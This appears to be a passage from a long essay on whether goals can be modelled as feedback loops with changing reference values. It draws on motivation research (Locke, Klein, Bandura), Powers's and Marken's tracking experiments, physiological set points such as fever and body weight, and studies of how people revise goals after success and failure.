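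There is also little evidence about the mechanism. Ashby wrote that direct evidence for the sudden internal changes his theory requires was "almost entirely lacking", although he noted that nobody had looked for them systematically. Half a century later, Di Paolo (2006) still wrote in lecture slides that the actual mechanisms in real organisms "remain to be specified".

### People who raise their own goals

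Psychologists who study motivation at work have argued about a more practical version of the same question. For example, a runner who has been trying to finish ten kilometres in 50 minutes succeeds, and the next day decides to aim for 48. The new target raises the error from zero to two minutes, which a loop that only reduces errors would never do.

Locke concludes that human action begins with creating a discrepancy, and quotes Bandura in support. Bandura distinguishes "reactive feedback control" from "proactive control", in which people set a challenging standard and then estimate the effort it will take. Bandura says that once people have met a standard, they generally set a higher one. Locke adds that if people mainly wanted to remove discrepancies, they could lower each goal to match what they had already achieved, or have no goals at all.

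Klein replies that the discrepancy comes from a higher loop. In his example, a salesperson with a quota of $100,000 for the quarter sells only $20,000 in the first month. To make up the shortfall, the salesperson aims to sell $40,000 in each of the next two months, and to do that, aims to contact ten new clients a week. Both targets create new discrepancies, which exist because reducing them helps to reduce the quarterly one. In higher loops, the salesperson pursues the quota for a bonus, the bonus for a new house, and the house for the family.

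The runner fits this pattern too. Suppose the runner wants to get faster by two minutes a year. This goal is a rate of improvement, so there is an error once the runner's time stops falling. Setting a target of 48 minutes creates an error in the lower loop and begins to remove the error in the higher one. Feedback loops can therefore create discrepancies, and Locke is wrong if he means that no arrangement of them could.

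Locke anticipates this reply and says it only moves the problem, asking why anyone would have a hierarchy of goals if reducing tension is the ideal. But this treats a small error as what the person wants. A thermostat set to 20°C acts on the error to maintain a temperature. It doesn't turn down its own dial, because nothing connects the error to the dial. The salesperson could remove the monthly error by lowering the monthly target, but that would increase the quarterly error. The argument fails only at the top of the hierarchy, where lowering the standard doesn't increase the error in any higher loop.

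Klein concedes that goal hierarchies "to an extent" move the problem to a higher level. He says the hierarchies end in abstract principles, such as moral ones, and that control theory may not satisfactorily explain where these principles come from, though he thinks rival theories of work motivation do no better. Locke considers the possible origins and rejects most of them. He argues that people are not passive products of their surroundings. He also argues that human activities vary too much within and between cultures for people to be born with instincts that fix their ends. He accepts that goals help people meet their needs, but denies that all needs work, as hunger does, by reducing tension.

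The point about variety is weaker than it looks, because a few inherited standards could lead to very different goals in people with different surroundings and different luck. The homeostat similarly found different settings on different occasions, and each kept the magnet in the centre. Locke also insists that people are born without ideas, but this is compatible with Powers's theory, since an inherited reference value for blood sugar is not an idea.

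Klein's own objection to Bandura is that people often meet a standard, decide that it is good enough, and turn to something else. If they always set themselves harder goals, he argues, researchers and managers would not have needed to introduce challenging goals from outside. This is a fair point against a general rule that success raises ambition, but control theory still has to explain which runners will go for 48 minutes and which will take up cycling.

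In Klein's model, people choose a goal according to how attainable and valuable it seems, which is not a feedback process. Locke objects that this idea comes from expectancy theory, an older account of motivation. He counts eight of the model's 33 hypotheses as borrowed from that theory and fifteen from his own goal theory. Klein answers that the feedback loop shows how the borrowed parts fit together. He can also say that a goal's value depends partly on the higher goals it serves. But comparing several possible goals is a different operation from subtracting a sensed value from a reference, and a single feedback loop does not compare goals.

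A higher loop explains a goal only if we know something about the loop besides the behaviour it is meant to explain. The helicopter explains why the soldier's arm moves, because someone can radio the pilot to change course and see whether the arm follows. The salesperson's quota is nearly as good an explanation. Klein predicts that the salesperson will stop looking for ten new clients a week if existing customers start to order enough, and a manager could check that. But saying that the runner raises targets because of a higher goal of raising targets only describes the behaviour again. Higher loops can therefore explain many changes of goal, but not why a person has the highest goals. To explain those, the theory relies on inheritance and reorganisation, for which the evidence is weakest.

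### Goals that drift towards performance

Locke thinks it obvious that people do not usually lower their goals to match what they have achieved. Yet it seems to happen often enough in organisations to have a name, *goal erosion*, in system dynamics, a field that simulates organisations and economies as networks of feedback loops. The simplest version needs one change to the loop used earlier. Performance p still moves towards the goal r, but the goal now also moves towards performance:

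p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.3[r(t) − p(t)]

r(t+1) = r(t) − 0.1[r(t) − p(t)]

| Step | Performance | Goal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 84 | 36 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 78.2 | 13.0 |

Each step removes four tenths of the error, three tenths by improving performance and one tenth by lowering the goal. Performance therefore rises by three quarters of the original gap and the goal falls by the remaining quarter, so they meet at 75. Anyone who judged the result by the error alone would call it a complete success, and the error shrinks faster than it would with a fixed goal.

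Nothing in the loop returns the goal to 100, either. If bad luck lowers performance from 75 to 35, the goal and performance will meet again at 65, because the goal closes a quarter of every gap. A lucky jump from 75 to 115 would raise the goal to 85 in the same way. The goal therefore comes to depend partly on what has happened to the system.

After a shortfall, a higher loop would usually raise the target. Klein's salesperson began with an average target of $33,333 a month and sold $20,000 in the first month. Because the quarterly quota is fixed, the target for each remaining month rises to $40,000. If the monthly target instead fell by a tenth of the gap, as in the equations, it would be $32,000. Klein also says that a salesperson may reluctantly lower the quota two weeks into the final month, after deciding that it is out of reach. The theory therefore needs a way to predict whether failure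 will raise or lower a goal.

Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulate a more realistic kind of erosion. In their example, a company tries to raise customer satisfaction from 60 to 80 per cent in a year. The managers' stated goal doesn't change, but the staff gradually come to judge their normal performance by an average of past results. An unstated goal drifts towards that average, and the staff work towards it instead of the stated one. If past results are weighted heavily, the unstated goal can fall below current performance.

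In another simulation, Barlas and Yasarcan make the unstated goal depend equally on past results and on the stated goal. The unstated goal still falls at first, but then both it and performance climb back to the stated goal. The same thing happens in the simple equations if the goal also recovers a twentieth of its distance from 100 at each step: it drops to just under 80 by the fifth step, then slowly returns to 100. Even a weak pull towards a fixed value eventually reverses the erosion, whereas without one the goal settles wherever performance meets it.

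Barlas and Yasarcan regard this guaranteed recovery as a weakness of the model. Real programmes have deadlines, and staff who come to believe a target is impossible may let their own goal keep falling. But if people can lose faith in the stated goal, its influence on them also changes, and the modeller again has to specify what changes it.

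## How to tell a changing goal from no goal at all

If a goal can be a moving value, and can also drift with past results, a theorist can find a goal in any behaviour whatever. The simple loop used earlier moves by a fraction k of its error at each step, so anyone with a record of its path can work backwards to the reference value:

r(t) = p(t) + [p(t+1) − p(t)]/k

Suppose the wind blows a leaf along a pavement to positions 0, 3, 1 and 6. A feedback loop with k = 0.5 and reference values of 6, −1 and 11 would move in exactly the same way. We could calculate reference values just as well for a share price, a man wandering at random or any other path, so being able to calculate them doesn't explain the movement.

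People also see goals that are not there. In a demonstration described in *More Mind Readings*, a collection of papers by the psychologist Richard Marken, two people pull on a pair of rubber bands knotted together, and one of them tries to keep the knot over a mark on the table. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) asked observers what a person doing this was trying to achieve. Most got it wrong. Some thought the person was drawing two kangaroos boxing, because the person's finger traced that shape while keeping the knot still.

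### Disturbing a suspected goal

Control theorists guard against such mistakes with the *test for the controlled variable*. An investigator guesses which variable someone is controlling, applies a disturbance that should change it, and works out how far it would move if nobody opposed the disturbance. If it moves much less than that, the investigator checks whether the person's own actions limited the change. Powers adds another step, stopping the person from sensing the variable to see whether control disappears.

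The test can work even if the goal is moving. If two runs of the simple loop have the same moving reference, but somebody pushes the sensed value 8 units off course in one of them, the difference between the runs shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. The reference's path doesn't affect this difference because it cancels when we subtract one run from the other. By contrast, a leaf pushed 8 centimetres along the pavement in a steady wind stays 8 centimetres ahead of where it would have been.

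A marble in a bowl also rolls back after a push, so earlier definitions of goal-directedness had trouble excluding it. The check on sensing excludes it because the marble has no sensor that one could cover to stop it from rolling back.

The test can also show that a plausible guess is wrong. According to one theory, baseball fielders catch a high ball by running so as to cancel its apparent acceleration. *More Mind Readings* describes how McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser mounted a video camera on fielders' shoulders to record roughly what they saw. Different throws and hits, which are disturbances, changed the apparent acceleration a great deal, so the fielders were not controlling it. The ball's image, however, moved in a straight line whichever way the ball flew. The straightness of that path is a controlled variable with no fixed endpoint, because the image has to keep moving to trace a line.

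### Tracking experiments

In the experiments that Powers reported in 1978, a person held a control stick and watched a short bar of light on a screen. Sixty times a second, a computer set the bar's height by adding the stick's position to a slowly varying random number. Practised people who tried to keep the bar level with a row of dots held it there to within about 2 per cent of the full scale. Their hand movements mirrored the random number, with a correlation usually above .99. Yet they could detect that number only through the bar, and the bar's correlation with it was usually below .1.

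One of these experiments bears directly on process goals. The person moved the bar up and down in a slow rhythm of their choice. At first the stick and the bar moved alike. When the computer added the disturbance, the bar kept its rhythm but the stick's movements became irregular. The person was evidently controlling the rhythm on the screen rather than only repeating practised hand movements. Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he said was not good enough for serious work. The person was also supposed to keep to the same pattern throughout.

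Another experiment used four bars, each with its own disturbance, and a stick that moved all four at once. People picked one bar and held it steady while the other three wandered. When a strip of cardboard covered the chosen bar, they lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference. People could also keep two bars level with each other, or three in a straight line. They could control only one of these things at a time with the stick, and nothing in the apparatus determined which.

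In a 1983 study reprinted in *More Mind Readings*, Marken tested whether an outsider could detect a change of goal during a run. Each of two people used a joystick to move either a square or a diamond from side to side as they pleased. The joystick moved both symbols, and each symbol also had its own random disturbance. At random moments in a ten-minute run, a tone was the signal to switch to the other symbol. An outsider could not tell from the symbols' paths which one the person was moving on purpose.

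A computer calculated a *stability factor* for the square. This is the variance the square's position would have if joystick and disturbance were unrelated, divided by the variance it actually had. A value near 1 means nobody is controlling the square. Marken took values above 1.2 as evidence of control, because without control they should occur only 5 per cent of the time. In the bottom row of the table, a person moved the joystick without looking at the screen.

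| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Second person | 1.86 | 1.14 | 2.01 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| Not looking | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

Both people's values rise and fall in step with the tones, as they should if they were switching symbols. The evidence for any single period is weaker. The first person's third value only just reaches the threshold, and the last value in the bottom row passes it although that person could not see the square. With seven values and a 5 per cent chance of error for each, at least one false alarm would occur in about 30 per cent of runs.

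Switching symbols is a small example of replacing one goal with another. Marken's online demonstration in *The Test for the Controlled Variable* lets visitors try this with three characters who dodge a stream of doughnuts. The program correlates each character's movements with the disturbance to that character, and picks the character with the lowest correlation.

### When the goal itself keeps moving

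Marken's values are modest compared with the near-perfect control in Powers's experiments, and a little algebra suggests why. Suppose someone controls the square perfectly while moving it about at will. The joystick has to supply the intended movement and also cancel the disturbance. If the intended movement has variance M and the disturbance has variance D, the joystick's variance is M + D. Without control, we would expect the square's variance to be M + 2D. Its actual variance is just M, so:

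stability factor = 1 + 2D/M

If the person moves the square about as much as the disturbance would, the factor is 3. If M is ten times D, the factor is only 1.2, so even perfect control would only just reach Marken's threshold. It is therefore harder to show that people have a goal when they vary it more.

In a later experiment, people moved one of five objects in a pattern of their choosing. To find out which one, Marken calculated a running correlation between each object's position and the disturbance to it. Intended movements are unrelated to a random disturbance, so over enough time the correlation for the controlled object should be close to zero, however much the person moves it. This method reliably identified the right object without anyone having to guess where the person wanted it from moment to moment.

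The method takes time, though. With a gain of 0.5, the effect of an 8-unit push takes seven steps to fall below a tenth of a unit. An observer can watch the recovery if the reference stays constant for that long. If the reference changes at every step, no single recovery is visible, and the observer must either average over many disturbances or find out the reference value another way. In *Detection of Intention*, Marken recommends smooth, slow disturbances for a similar demonstration with cars on a screen, presumably because people can cancel such disturbances more completely.

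The reference must also not move toward wherever the disturbance pushes the system. In the example of goal erosion, a quarter of every gap was closed by lowering the goal, so the system recovered only three quarters of a loss. A weak loop with a fixed goal would eventually recover all of it, so full recovery is one way to tell a weak loop from an eroding goal. If a man always decided that he wanted to be wherever the wind had just blown him, he would be indistinguishable from a leaf. It seems right to treat the two alike, since a goal that can never conflict with what happens does not guide behaviour.

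### Estimating the reference beforehand

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) avoided fitting a reference to the same behaviour it was meant to explain. One person used a handle to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down a screen. In the first phase, the target moved at a steady speed, and Bourbon and Powers used the results to estimate the distance the person kept between cursor and target and how quickly the person corrected errors. The distance was about one unit on a screen 200 units high.

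They then kept both numbers fixed and predicted how the person would move under new conditions, before the person had tried them. In the second phase, the target changed speed unpredictably. In the third, a hidden random disturbance also moved the cursor. The researchers compared their control model with a stimulus-response model, in which the hand followed the target, and with a model that repeated a plan learned in the first phase. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the person's.

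| Model | Steady target | Changing speed | Changing speed and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | .977 | .989 | .296 |
| Learned plan | .977 | .230 | .119 |
| Control loop | .989 | .981 | .996 |

The control model clearly outperformed the learned-plan model, but the learned-plan model was easy to beat. The researchers built it themselves and did not let it update its plan during a run. They argue that a planner that kept comparing its plan with the screen would be a control system.

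The figure of .996 also reveals less about the person's mind than it seems to. Anyone who keeps the cursor near the target has to move the handle in almost exactly the way that cancels the disturbance, whatever is going on in their head. Powers had himself warned in 1978 that a neat relation between disturbance and response may reflect the apparatus and not the person. The result does show that this person was controlling the distance between cursor and target.

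An experiment could show the model to be wrong, which counts in its favour. In a 1989 experiment with a model of the same kind, Marken and Powers secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and the model moved the cursor the wrong way. The person then recovered but the model did not, so Marken and Powers added a second loop to the model that could reverse the first.

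Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, repeated the approach with twenty adults. Each completed 45 one-minute runs, the last fifteen a week after the others. From each person's first fifteen runs, they estimated a reference value, a delay and two numbers describing how strongly the person reacted. These estimates were consistent from one occasion to the next, and each person's own model predicted their later movements better than models fitted to other people. The reference value is therefore more than a number chosen to suit one recording. But it is a preferred gap between two marks on a screen, and it stayed much the same while the target moved, which makes this a case of tracking, the least controversial kind of changing goal.

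Even in such simple tasks, good overall predictions may not identify the right variable. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* simulated two ways of balancing an unstable cursor, by controlling its position and by controlling its velocity. Over 500 trials at each level of difficulty, the two had similar success rates, and both resembled the humans and monkeys. They looked different only in individual trials. The woman travelling to Istanbul presented the same problem, because controlling her rate or her position along a path would have produced the same journey until a strike held her up.

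### Fever and moving levels in the body

The body is a better place to test whether reference values really move, because physiologists can disturb it in ways the subject does not choose.

A temperature of 40°C does not in itself show that someone's reference value has risen, since a runner with heatstroke may be just as hot as a patient with flu. But as the runner overheats, they sweat, their skin flushes and they look for shade. A patient whose fever is rising shivers and asks for another blanket. If a patient with a steady fever is cooled, the shivering returns even though they are still far above normal temperature. The patient's reference value has risen, while the runner is hot because the heat has overwhelmed the body's means of keeping to an unchanged reference value.

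Physiologists also have evidence, besides the temperature itself, that the reference rises during a fever. During an infection the body produces prostaglandin E2, which acts on the part of the brain that regulates temperature. Ibuprofen reduces its production and brings down a fever, but it does not cure heatstroke.

It is less clear that the brain stores a single target temperature. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued in *Thermoregulation* (2007) that shivering, sweating and changes in skin blood flow each have their own threshold and work largely independently. The "set point" would then be a summary of where they balance. On that view, a fever shifts several thresholds, and the body still defends the higher temperature.

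Nicholas Mrosovsky called this kind of change *rheostasis* (*Rheostasis*, 1990). The body defends a particular level at any given moment, but the level changes over time. The change may be a reaction to an event, such as an infection, or part of a programme, as when ground squirrels fatten up and then grow thin over the year.

A hen sitting on eggs eats little and loses weight even with food beside her. Her reference weight may be falling, sitting may keep her from eating enough to maintain a fixed reference weight, or nothing may be regulating her weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hens start at 1,000 grams and lose 10 grams a day, and that an experimenter takes away one hen's food until she weighs 850 grams on day nine, when the others weigh 910. If her reference were falling, she would eat until she caught up with the other hens and then go on losing weight with them. If her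 reference were still 1,000 grams, or if nothing regulated her weight, she would have no reason to make up this particular 60-gram difference. Mrosovsky and colleagues found that real hens do catch up and then continue losing weight, and squirrels deprived of food likewise return to the weight that suits the time of year.

This is about as close as anyone has come to observing a changing reference value in an animal. The experimenter can estimate the reference value for each day from the undisturbed hens, rather than inferring it from the starved hen.

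In *Allostasis* (1988), Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed a more radical change to the idea of a set point. They pointed out that blood pressure falls during sleep and rises with activity or alarm, and argued that a healthy body does not regulate it to a constant value. In allostasis, or stability through change, the brain predicts what the body will soon need and adjusts many quantities together in advance.

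One could read this as a denial that blood pressure has a reference value, or as a claim that the brain keeps moving that value. Exercise experiments favour the second reading. Sensors in the neck arteries normally help counteract sudden pressure changes, and researchers can stimulate them by applying suction or pressure through a collar. During exercise the reflex still works, but around a higher pressure than at rest. Sterling and Eyer are still right about anticipation. The heart speeds up before a race begins, when the muscles are not yet short of anything, and a loop with a constant reference could not explain that.

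### Set point or settling point

Body weight is harder to interpret. Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, find no consensus and describe three competing models. In the *set point* model, the brain receives signals about the body's stores from fat and other tissues, and corrects departures from a target level. In the *settling point* model, weight stops changing wherever intake and expenditure balance, without feedback control. In the *dual intervention point* model, the body defends an upper and a lower limit, and weight is free to settle between them.

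*Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* compares a settling point to the level of a lake. When it rains more, the lake rises until more water flows out, and then stays at its new level. A simple version for the body assumes that each month a person gains g kilograms from food and loses a fraction b of their weight through the energy they burn:

W(t+1) = W(t) + g − bW(t)

With g = 7 and b = 0.1, weight settles at g/b, or 70 kilograms. If an illness takes off 8 kilograms, the gap shrinks to 7.2 the next month and 6.5 the month after. In fact we can rewrite the equation as:

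W(t+1) = W(t) + b[g/b − W(t)]

This is the heater's equation, with b as the gain and 70 kilograms where the reference value would be. But nothing in the lake stores that number or compares anything with it, so recovery from a disturbance cannot settle the dispute.

Several popular arguments for a set point fail for this reason. *Obesity*, a recent review, calculates that one surplus slice of bread a day would add 20 kilograms in ten years, and infers from clinical experience that the body must have a way of preventing this. But in the lake model, the extra bread adds weight only until the heavier body burns it off. *Progression to Obesity* reports that individuals' weight typically varies by 0.5 per cent over six to ten weeks and by 3 to 4 per cent over five years, but steady habits could equally explain this stability.

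A hidden disturbance is more informative. The diabetes drug canagliflozin makes people lose about 360 kilocalories of sugar a day in their urine without noticing. In *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (2016), Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues calculated patients' food intake from weight records in a year-long trial. For every kilogram the patients lost, they ate about 100 kilocalories more a day and burned only about 20 to 30 fewer. At those rates, weight loss should stop at about 3 kilograms, whereas it would have continued to about 14 without the change in appetite.

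This is strong evidence against a purely passive settling point, at least for weight loss, because rain does not increase when a lake falls. The body senses its fat partly through leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. Mice that cannot make leptin overeat and become extremely fat until they are given it, which is the physiological version of covering the bar with cardboard. But extra leptin does little for most obese people, which suggests that the body opposes a shortage of fat more strongly than a surplus. The dual intervention point model fits this better than a single set point does.

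The rise in obesity across whole populations is also hard to explain if each person has a fixed set point. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* discusses evidence that long-term overeating may shift the set point upwards. That could be true, or the theorist could be moving the set point to wherever the weight has gone, as with the leaf's reference value.

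If the set point has risen, though, the bodies of people who have become heavy should resist weight loss from the new level. Leibel, Rosenbaum and Hirsch tested this in *Changes in Energy Expenditure Resulting from Altered Body Weight* (1995). When they held people at 10 per cent below their usual weight, the energy those people burned fell by 6 to 8 kilocalories a day for every kilogram of lean tissue, both in obese people and in people who had never been obese. At 10 per cent above their usual weight, both groups burned more. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*, another recent review, likewise cites many overfeeding studies in which the body's responses were the reverse of those to dieting.

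These results favour a defended level that can rise, though exactly what rises is uncertain. According to *Obesity*, fat tissue keeps an epigenetic memory (lasting chemical marks that affect which genes are active) that opposes weight loss. But marks that made fat cells store energy more readily could work like a narrower outlet from the lake, raising the water level without storing a target. Müller and colleagues also find no consistent evidence of biological control in observational studies of large populations, and think that food, surroundings and culture may override whatever control exists.

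### Goals without a stored reference

Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for a stored target. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, start from the idea that a system's purpose is what it does. A leaf goes wherever the wind takes it, whereas a sailing boat can zigzag against the wind. On this view, the boat is goal-directed because its actions keep producing the same pattern in varied conditions. That pattern can be an end state or a pattern in time that stays stable while everything in the system keeps changing.

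Busseniers and colleagues try to show how such patterns could arise from chemical reactions with no designer. Suppose substance *a* turns into *b*, *b* turns into *c*, and *c* turns back into *b*. Nothing replaces *a*, so it runs out, while *b* and *c* keep renewing each other. They would say that a substance's goal is to remain, that reactions consuming it are disturbances, and that reactions producing it are actions.

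A network can keep renewing each of its substances and still run down. If two units of a make one of b, and one of b makes one of a, each substance produces the other, but eight units of a become four of b, then four of a, then two of b. To count as self-maintaining, a network must therefore be able to produce at least as much of each substance as it uses up.

The lasting pair of b and c would do poorly on the test for a controlled variable. If somebody removes half of both, no reaction makes up the loss, and the remaining half keeps circulating. The network keeps both substances present but does not control their amounts. Preserving them in this way may be a plausible first step towards goal-directedness, but as a definition it risks including the marble again. Busseniers and colleagues try to prevent this by also requiring the parts of a system to work together.

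The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a different case against stored references in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example is James Watt's governor for steam engines. Two heavy balls hang from arms on a spinning shaft driven by the engine. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows, they drop and open it. An engineer could do the same job with a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates a correction. Watt's governor has no separate steps, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. Van Gelder suggested that much of human thinking might work more like the governor than like the calculating device.

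The governor passes the test for a controlled variable. A heavier load hardly changes the engine's speed, and jamming the arms ends the control. Yet the governor has no separate reference signal, so passing the test does not prove that a system contains one. A defender of feedback models can answer that the governor still has a reference value, fixed by the weight of the balls and the length of the linkage. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone has to adjust the linkage to make the governor hold a new speed, whereas a person can adopt a new goal on hearing a tone. That ability is easier to explain if the person's goal is a signal that other parts of the brain can alter.

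Carver and Scheier came to think that both accounts were partly right. In *Is Behavior Controlled or Does It Emerge?*, a late chapter of their book on self-regulation, they ask whether they have been misleading their readers. Their later article, *Control Processes and Self-Organization as Complementary Principles Underlying Behavior* (2002), contrasts a person who has a goal in mind and monitors progress with a system drawn towards some states and away from others by many simultaneous influences. They suggest that these processes can combine, and that self-organisation may produce goal values.

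A group of friends might end up in the same café every Friday because it is near the station and usually has a free table, without anyone having chosen it. At first, they would switch to another café if roadworks made it more convenient. After a year, they might walk round the roadworks to reach their usual café. Getting there would have become a goal, even though their Fridays had looked the same until the roadworks began.

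Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, warns that psychologists often infer a goal from behaviour and then use that goal to explain the same behaviour. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have only a few sensors wired to their motors but seem to observers to have desires and fears. In Hommel's own theory, a person has several criteria at once, from hunger to an experimenter's instructions, and possible actions compete until the one that best matches these criteria wins. Behaviour that seems to pursue one goal may therefore be a compromise between many criteria, and need not be very coherent.

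Hommel does not rule out goals stored in the brain. He cites experiments in which people start a movement faster when its expected result is compatible with it, such as a result that appears on the same side as the response. The brain must already represent the result in some form for it to affect the start of the movement. These experiments are good evidence for stored goals that last a fraction of a second, but they do not show that a stored goal guides someone through a ten-year career.

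## Experiments on how people pursue and revise goals

Psychologists who study goals that last for weeks or months usually ask people what their goals are. A student names the grade she is aiming for, sits the exam, sees her result and names a goal for the next exam. Researchers therefore do not have to infer the reference value from her behaviour. But the stated goal may not be the one she is working towards, as with the staff in Barlas and Yasarcan's simulated company, who stated one goal and worked towards another.

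### Revision in proportion to error

If people adjust their goals by a feedback rule, a large miss should change the next goal more than a small one. Under the equation for goal erosion, for example, someone who aims for 100 and scores 80 will next aim for 98, while someone who scores 120 will aim for 102.

Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, pooled 29 correlations from 21 studies. People usually raised or kept their goals after success and lowered them after failure, and they made bigger changes when the gap between goal and performance was bigger. The correlation between gap and revision averaged .51 and ranged from .08 to .83. Most participants were university students.

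Theobald and colleagues warn that the average correlation of .51 may be too high, because researchers subtract the old goal from performance to get the gap and from the new goal to get the revision. If the old goal, the performance and the new goal were unrelated random numbers with the same variance, the gap and the revision would still correlate at .5, because an unusually high old goal lowers both. Real goals are less erratic. If the old goal correlates at .5 with both the performance and the new goal, and performance has no influence of its own on the new goal, the spurious correlation is .25. The overlap could therefore account for a good part of the .51.

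Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling the feedback. In *The role of feedback, causal attributions, and self-efficacy in goal revision*, Tolli and Schmidt (2008) gave people good or bad feedback on an anagram task. Good feedback made people more confident, which led them to set higher goals, and bad feedback did the reverse.

Lin, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between Goal Setting, Performance, and Emotions in Self-Regulated Learning*, use a statistical model instead. Leaving out a term for emotions, it predicts the next goal like this:

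next goal = c + a × goal + b × (performance − goal)

Because the last goal has its own term, b measures only the influence of performance. In the first of two studies, 357 adults in Britain did three-digit arithmetic in twenty blocks of two minutes. Before each block, they stated how many answers they wanted to get right. The next goal was about 0.27 higher than it would otherwise have been for each correct answer above the current goal, and about 0.48 lower for each answer short of it. The model fitted the data worse without the gap in this equation.

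The payments may have encouraged people to revise in this way. Participants earned a point for each right answer, plus a bonus of ten times their goal if they reached it. Someone who got eight right received 80 bonus points if the goal was eight and none if it was nine. It was therefore safer to aim slightly below one's likely score, and people did so on average, setting a goal of 7.1 and scoring 8.4.

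People may also have been learning what they could do. Schmidt (2012), in *The Setting of Personal Goals as a Bayesian Calibration Process*, treats goal setting as a kind of statistical updating, in which people combine their expectations with their latest results. In a simple version, a beginner's initial estimate of her ability is as uncertain as a single score. She should then move her estimate halfway towards her first score, a third of the way towards her second and a quarter of the way towards her third, because each score leaves her surer. Each step corrects a fraction of the error, as in a feedback loop, but the fraction shrinks with experience, whereas a loop with a constant gain would correct the same fraction every time. Lin and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it keeps b the same throughout the session.

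### Failure that raises the next goal

Klein's salesperson, who has a quota for the quarter, sets a higher monthly target after a bad month, which is the opposite of the usual result. Theobald and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the smaller goals add up to a fixed total. Their example is a student who has to summarise 70 pages in ten days, or seven a day. If she manages only four on the first day, 66 pages remain for nine days, and her daily goal should rise to about 7.3. If she manages ten, it should fall to about 6.7. A student who aims to learn 30 French words a day has no total to complete, so she can lower her goal if she finds she can manage only 20.

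Most of the studies in the review used tasks in which smaller goals did not add up to a larger one. An early exception is Campion and Lord's 1982 study of students' goals for their exams and for the course as a whole. A sizeable share of the students who missed the grade they wanted on one midterm aimed higher on the next. Students also lowered their goals for the course, but usually only after failing repeatedly. This fits a hierarchy in which the upper loop changes more slowly. But the percentages of students who raised or lowered their goals show only the direction of revision, not whether it was proportional to the error. Theobald and colleagues found only three studies of goals that add up, and one of those did not examine how people revised the smaller goals.

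Lin and colleagues' second study used data from 305 German medical students preparing for a state exam on an online platform. On about 30 days each, the students stated how many practice questions they intended to answer. When they fell short, a larger shortfall led to a higher goal the next time (b ≈ −0.13). Lin and colleagues suggest that the students were afraid of falling behind.

That is plausible, but it explains only half of the result. A student with a fixed total to complete should also aim lower after an unusually good day, but these students aimed slightly higher, with a b of 0.06. The two studies also differed in many other ways, including the payments and the time between goals. A better test would give some students a fixed number of questions to finish by the exam and others no total, with everything else the same.

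Deadlines also affect how people revise their goals. Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. Athletes who missed their goals by a large margin were more likely to lower them, both for the next competition and for the season. Theobald and colleagues report that they were more likely to do this in the second half of the season.

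A 400-metre runner who wants to improve from 51 seconds to 50 in eight weeks has to gain an eighth of a second a week. If she is still running 51 with two weeks left, the error is the same, but she has to gain half a second a week, four times the original rate. A rule that uses only the size of the error would not capture this change. How the athletes explained missing a goal also affected how much they revised their goals, in particular whether they thought the cause would last. Since nobody assigned athletes to succeed or fail, something else, such as an injury, could have caused both a bad result and a lower goal.

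### When success leads people to aim higher

Bandura claimed that people who have met a standard generally set a higher one. This is true on average, but there are exceptions. According to Theobald and colleagues, people are more likely to aim higher if they are confident in their ability. In a 2005 study by Ilies and Judge, success led people to raise goals for their own scores, but not goals for how they would compare with others.

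Locke and Bandura also say that people set goals above what they have already achieved. Donovan and Williams's athletes did this at the start of their season, but the people doing arithmetic for money aimed below their usual scores. Unlike the athletes, they could lose a bonus by aiming too high. Whether people create a discrepancy by setting themselves higher goals seems to depend partly on what they lose if they miss.

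Wang and Mukhopadhyay (2012) extended a feedback loop with a step in which the person revises the goal. According to a summary of the model by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012), larger errors lead to larger revisions, but with diminishing effect. For example, if missing a savings target by $100 lowers the next target by $20, then missing it by $400 should lower the next one by less than $80.

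Theobald and colleagues also compared different tasks. When people were exercising or saving money, success raised their goals considerably and failure lowered them less. With anagrams, failure lowered goals considerably and success hardly raised them. Theobald and colleagues describe exercising and saving as intrinsically valued, but saving is a poor example of something people do for its own sake, because they save in order to have the money later. The experiments may have compared goals that matter to people outside the laboratory with goals that do not. One of the experiments also had only 42 participants.

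These findings help predict whether a runner who has just finished ten kilometres in 50 minutes will next aim for 48 or take up cycling. A confident runner who cares about running is more likely to aim for 48. But a feedback loop that only subtracts a sensed value from a reference doesn't include confidence or caring, so a theorist has to add them.

### Letting a goal go

A runner who takes up cycling has replaced a goal. Theobald and colleagues left out studies of people who give up a goal altogether, but *The Life-Course Dynamics of Goal Pursuit and Goal Adjustment* (Brandtstädter and Rothermund, 2002) covers both revision and replacement. It describes two ways to close the gap between the life a person wants and the life they have. People can change their situation (the *assimilative* mode) or change their goals (the *accommodative* mode). A man who can no longer manage the stairs might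 install a lift, or he might come to feel that the ground floor is all he needs.

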